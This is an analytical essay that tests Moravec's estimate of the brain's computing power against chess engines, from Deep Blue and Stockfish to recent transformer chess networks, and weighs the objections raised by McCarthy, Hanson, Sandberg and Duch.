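If Moravec had kept his estimate from the 1970s, Deep Blue would have had more than three times the power of the whole brain, and no level of efficiency at chess, even 100%, could have reconciled the two figures. With his 1980s estimate and Hsu's count of instructions, Kasparov would have needed 80% of his brain's capacity for chess, which is hard to believe because his brain also had to handle vision and posture.

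Stockfish creates the opposite problem, because it needs only 120 MIPS to play like Kasparov. If the brain has 100 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency was about one part in a million. Moravec's 1991 essay implied roughly the same efficiency for an ordinary person playing chess. If we instead keep the 3% efficiency and change the brain estimate, the whole brain has only 4,000 MIPS, four times Moravec's figure for one retina. By his conversion, a 100-MIPS computer matches a housefly with 100,000 neurons, so an insect's brain would have nearly enough power to play like Kasparov if it could run the right program.

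### Whether any result could have counted against the estimate

If a computer of 30,000 MIPS had beaten Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov's efficiency would have come out at 0.03%, and Moravec could have pointed out that evolution never prepared the brain for chess. If the winning machine had needed a billion MIPS, the efficiency would have come out at 1,000%, which is impossible, but Moravec could have replied that the program was wasteful and a better one would need less. Only a proof that no program could play at that level on less than 100 million MIPS would have contradicted his estimate, and nobody knows how to prove that.

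This criticism is a little harsh. If the machine that beat Kasparov had run at a billion MIPS, many readers would have concluded that Moravec's estimate for the brain was too low. In 1997, when Deep Blue was the only champion-level machine, the match was therefore some evidence against estimates well below 3 million MIPS, provided that Kasparov's brain did not use a method that needed much less computation than Deep Blue's. It could not show that 100 million was a better estimate than 10 million or 10 billion. For that, Moravec would have needed a separate estimate of the brain's efficiency at chess, for example from measuring how much of the brain works on chess during a game and how well that tissue suits the task.

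Even this limited check stopped being useful once much smaller computers could play equally well. If 120 MIPS is enough for champion-level chess, then chess cannot rule out any estimate in the table.

### The defence from efficient programs

Moravec's best defence is that his brain estimate assumed very efficient programs on the smallest computer that suffices, not programs like Deep Blue's. Better chess programs such as Stockfish reduce the computing power needed to play at a given level, but they don't change how many edges a retina detects, so the retina still does the work of a 1,000 MIPS vision program.

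Better software affects the retina comparison much less than it affects the chess comparison. Even if a programmer cut Moravec's 100 instructions per detection to one, matching the retina would still take 10 MIPS and matching the brain 1 million. Better programs could therefore lower the estimate by a factor of 100 at most, as long as each detection takes at least one instruction. In chess, the computing power required has fallen by a factor of about 30,000.

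But this defence means that Deep Blue no longer supports Moravec's estimate. If the right figure for chess is the smallest computer that suffices, then Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was only an upper limit on that figure, and 3% was only an upper limit on Kasparov's efficiency. That limit is compatible with a brain of any size above the true requirement. The 3% reflected how IBM's engineers chose to play chess in 1997 at least as much as it reflected Kasparov.

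The defence also does not fully justify extending the estimate from the retina to the rest of the brain. Moravec assumed that the best program for any other piece of brain tissue would need as much computing per cubic centimetre as the best program for the retina. Chess was his only test of that assumption on a task beyond the eye. At the retina's ratio of computing to volume, Deep Blue corresponds to 48 cubic centimetres of brain and Stockfish 8 to about two cubic millimetres. If Kasparov used much more tissue than that, good programs need far less computing than the volume of tissue suggests, at least for chess.

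### McCarthy's case for better programs

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, had argued two decades before the match that programs mattered more than speed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Moravec was asking for a million times the processing power, but McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

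McCarthy suggested testing the claim by demonstrating human-level vision in slow motion, which should be possible if AI lacked only speed. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and the newer KL-10 could do it in about nine hours. McCarthy also called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known. Moravec kept the disputed sentence word for word in his 1978 version of the essay.

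Chess has a brute-force solution of this kind, because a slow computer with enough time can examine as many positions as a fast one. Chess also supports McCarthy's view of programming better than he could have known. In 1978 Moravec estimated that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, or just under 100 MIPS. Stockfish 8 needs close to that speed to match Kasparov. Leaving memory aside, the fastest computers of the 1970s could therefore have played chess at about champion level.

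Moravec was also partly right, since Deep Blue reached champion level largely by running known methods much faster. McCarthy had already granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase in power. Stockfish's development followed such a path, because its developers needed fast computers to find the improvements that now let it run on slow ones.

Moravec later answered in *Ripples and Puddles* that the sufficiency of existing hardware "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time before they could interpret any of it. This is a good answer about vision, but it weakens the chess argument, because chess is a reasoning game whose positions each fit into a few dozen bytes. If a small computer might be enough for reasoning, chess is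 a poor way to estimate the brain's computing power.

### Hanson on speed, knowledge and people

Hanson objected that processor speed limited progress in chess, while a lack of knowledge limited other fields. He also asked whose computers mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, he argued, the way to speed up AI would be to dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

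Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Their computers reach the target in year 20. If the same money pays for 125 researchers with eight times the power each, they reach it in year 17, and ten researchers on supercomputers reach it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

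Hanson pointed out that the model didn't specify how many trials AI needed, or how the rate of trials depended on people and machines. If adding researchers carried no penalty, he wrote, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

Computer chess came close to Moravec's case of ten researchers with supercomputers. A small team at IBM had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when, by Moravec's account, an ordinary AI program had about 500. At one doubling a year, ordinary researchers would have caught up around 2010. But a PC server drew with the world champion in 2002, because programmers had found ways to play well with less computing power. Even in the field best known for depending on processor speed, knowledge replaced a great deal of hardware. Hanson's distinction was therefore less sharp than it looked, which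 weakens Moravec's argument more than Hanson's.

Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, said speed was only one necessary condition for AI. He thought the right structure was relatively simple in chess, harder in Go and harder still in everyday thinking. Moravec replied that most of the field still underrated scale. He said a mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while AI's computers had fallen short of the brain by a factor of a hundred million. The comparison makes it plausible that scale matters, but it relies on the factor of a hundred million, which is the estimate in dispute.

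### Sandberg's doubts about both measurements

Sandberg had doubts about MIPS as a unit, so he expected estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. An error of that size could put Moravec's 3% anywhere from 0.3% to 30%. He also thought the retina was a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimised and repetitive and has to be flat. The cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network, which could compute much more in the same space.

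Moravec defended volume as the better guide and also objected to Sandberg's method of counting signals between neurons. He argued that the same end result can take very different amounts of switching, and that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". By that principle he should not have rated Deep Blue by its 200 million positions per second, because its final computation was one good chess move every few minutes, which a much smaller computer can produce.

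Sandberg's comments ended with the question "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec answered only indirectly, saying that robots with fast serial processors could use better methods than the brain, which is "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components". In chess, improvements in algorithms since then have been worth about 15 doublings of computing power.

The retina method did hold up well against another objection in the same discussion. Paul Hughes suggested that microtubules, which are structures inside each neuron, might also compute, and that this would raise the brain estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared the whole retina's output with a program's, so his figure already included every mechanism that contributed. This reply does not apply to Deep Blue's 3%, which is based on a count of the steps inside the machine.

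Moravec also checks the estimate using memory, and this check doesn't depend on Kasparov. With one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the usual ratio in computers. Sandberg accepted the figure of one byte. But the match is suggestive at best, because the usual ratio depends on what customers buy, and Moravec lists machines, from video processors to data libraries, that depart from it widely.

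### Chess networks that play without search

Deep Blue and Stockfish both search, so they may be weak evidence about human players, who look at very few positions. Since 2024, neural networks have offered a second route to strong chess. In the Google DeepMind study *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million adjustable parameters to judge moves without looking ahead. They had Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15 billion ratings and would take one processor 8,864 days. The network learned to predict these ratings. To choose a move, it rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating.

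The network built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. They give three possible reasons for the gap. People resign lost positions that the network might fail to win, the two rating pools may not match, and the network's occasional tactical mistakes may do more damage against programs. The network also had some help from Stockfish. When its five best moves all looked more than 99% certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish to check this and to choose among them, because the network tended to drift between winning plans.

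Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master". They note that nobody has tested such networks at classical time controls, which give human opponents longer to think, and that the only reported games against people outside online blitz are five against a player rated 2,100. The networks are therefore evidence about strong play, but not yet about play at Kasparov's level.

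DeepMind's network was not clearly the best of its kind. In the researchers' own tournament, an existing network from the Leela project scored 2,292 with a single evaluation per move, against 2,299 for DeepMind's. A participant in the forum discussion *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess* doubted that DeepMind's could be called the most advanced network that plays without search.

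Later networks reached the same strength with much less computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, treated the 64 squares as the network's basic units and let it learn how squares relate to one another, since a bishop's diagonal matters more than plain distance. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, made these relations change with the position. Their "policy" networks rank all the moves with one evaluation, while "value" networks evaluate the position after each possible move.

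The table gives the number of arithmetic operations per move. The last two columns are based on three minutes per move, which was Deep Blue's pace, and one instruction per operation. The ratings come from two tournaments, both anchored to DeepMind's figure of 2,299.

| Network | Operations per move | Rating | MIPS at three minutes a move | Share of 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2024 | 427 billion | 2,299 | 2,400 | 1 in 42,000 |
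| Monroe and Chalmers, large policy network, 2024 | 12.8 billion | 2,347 | 71 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Monroe and Chalmers, small policy network, 2024 | 214 million | 2,105 | 1.2 | 1 in 84 million |
| Monroe and colleagues, policy, 2026 | 7.6 billion | 2,374 | 42 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Monroe and colleagues, value, 2026 | 152 billion | 2,466 | 840 | 1 in 120,000 |

The figure of 427 billion is based on 20 legal moves per position. With Ruoss and colleagues' count of 30, it would be about 640 billion. The time allowed per move makes a bigger difference. At five seconds a move, DeepMind's network would need about 85,000 MIPS and the 2026 policy network 1,500, both still far below Deep Blue.

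In two years, better design reduced the computation needed for this level of play by a factor of 56. Anyone who had used DeepMind's network to estimate the efficiency of a master's brain in early 2024 would have had to divide the estimate by 56 in 2026, although human players had not changed. In the latest work, Miłosz and colleagues trained the 2026 design further by having it play against itself, without changing the computation per move. This raised its score on chess puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% and left its playing strength the same or slightly higher. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it solved more of them but lost about 260 rating points, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of playing strength.

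Training takes far more computation than playing. DeepMind's network processed about 41 billion examples during training. If learning from an example takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, a common rule of thumb, the total is about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. A computer with Moravec's 100 million MIPS would need ten months to perform them. Moravec predicted in 1997 that large computers at the factory would do the learning and "distill the results into efficient programs" for modest machines.

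Learning chess may need much more computing power than playing it, and Kasparov had to do both with the same brain. This may be a better argument for a high estimate of the brain's computing power than the one Moravec made. But his figure for Deep Blue counts only its speed during a game, so the computing power needed for learning can't justify the 3% figure.
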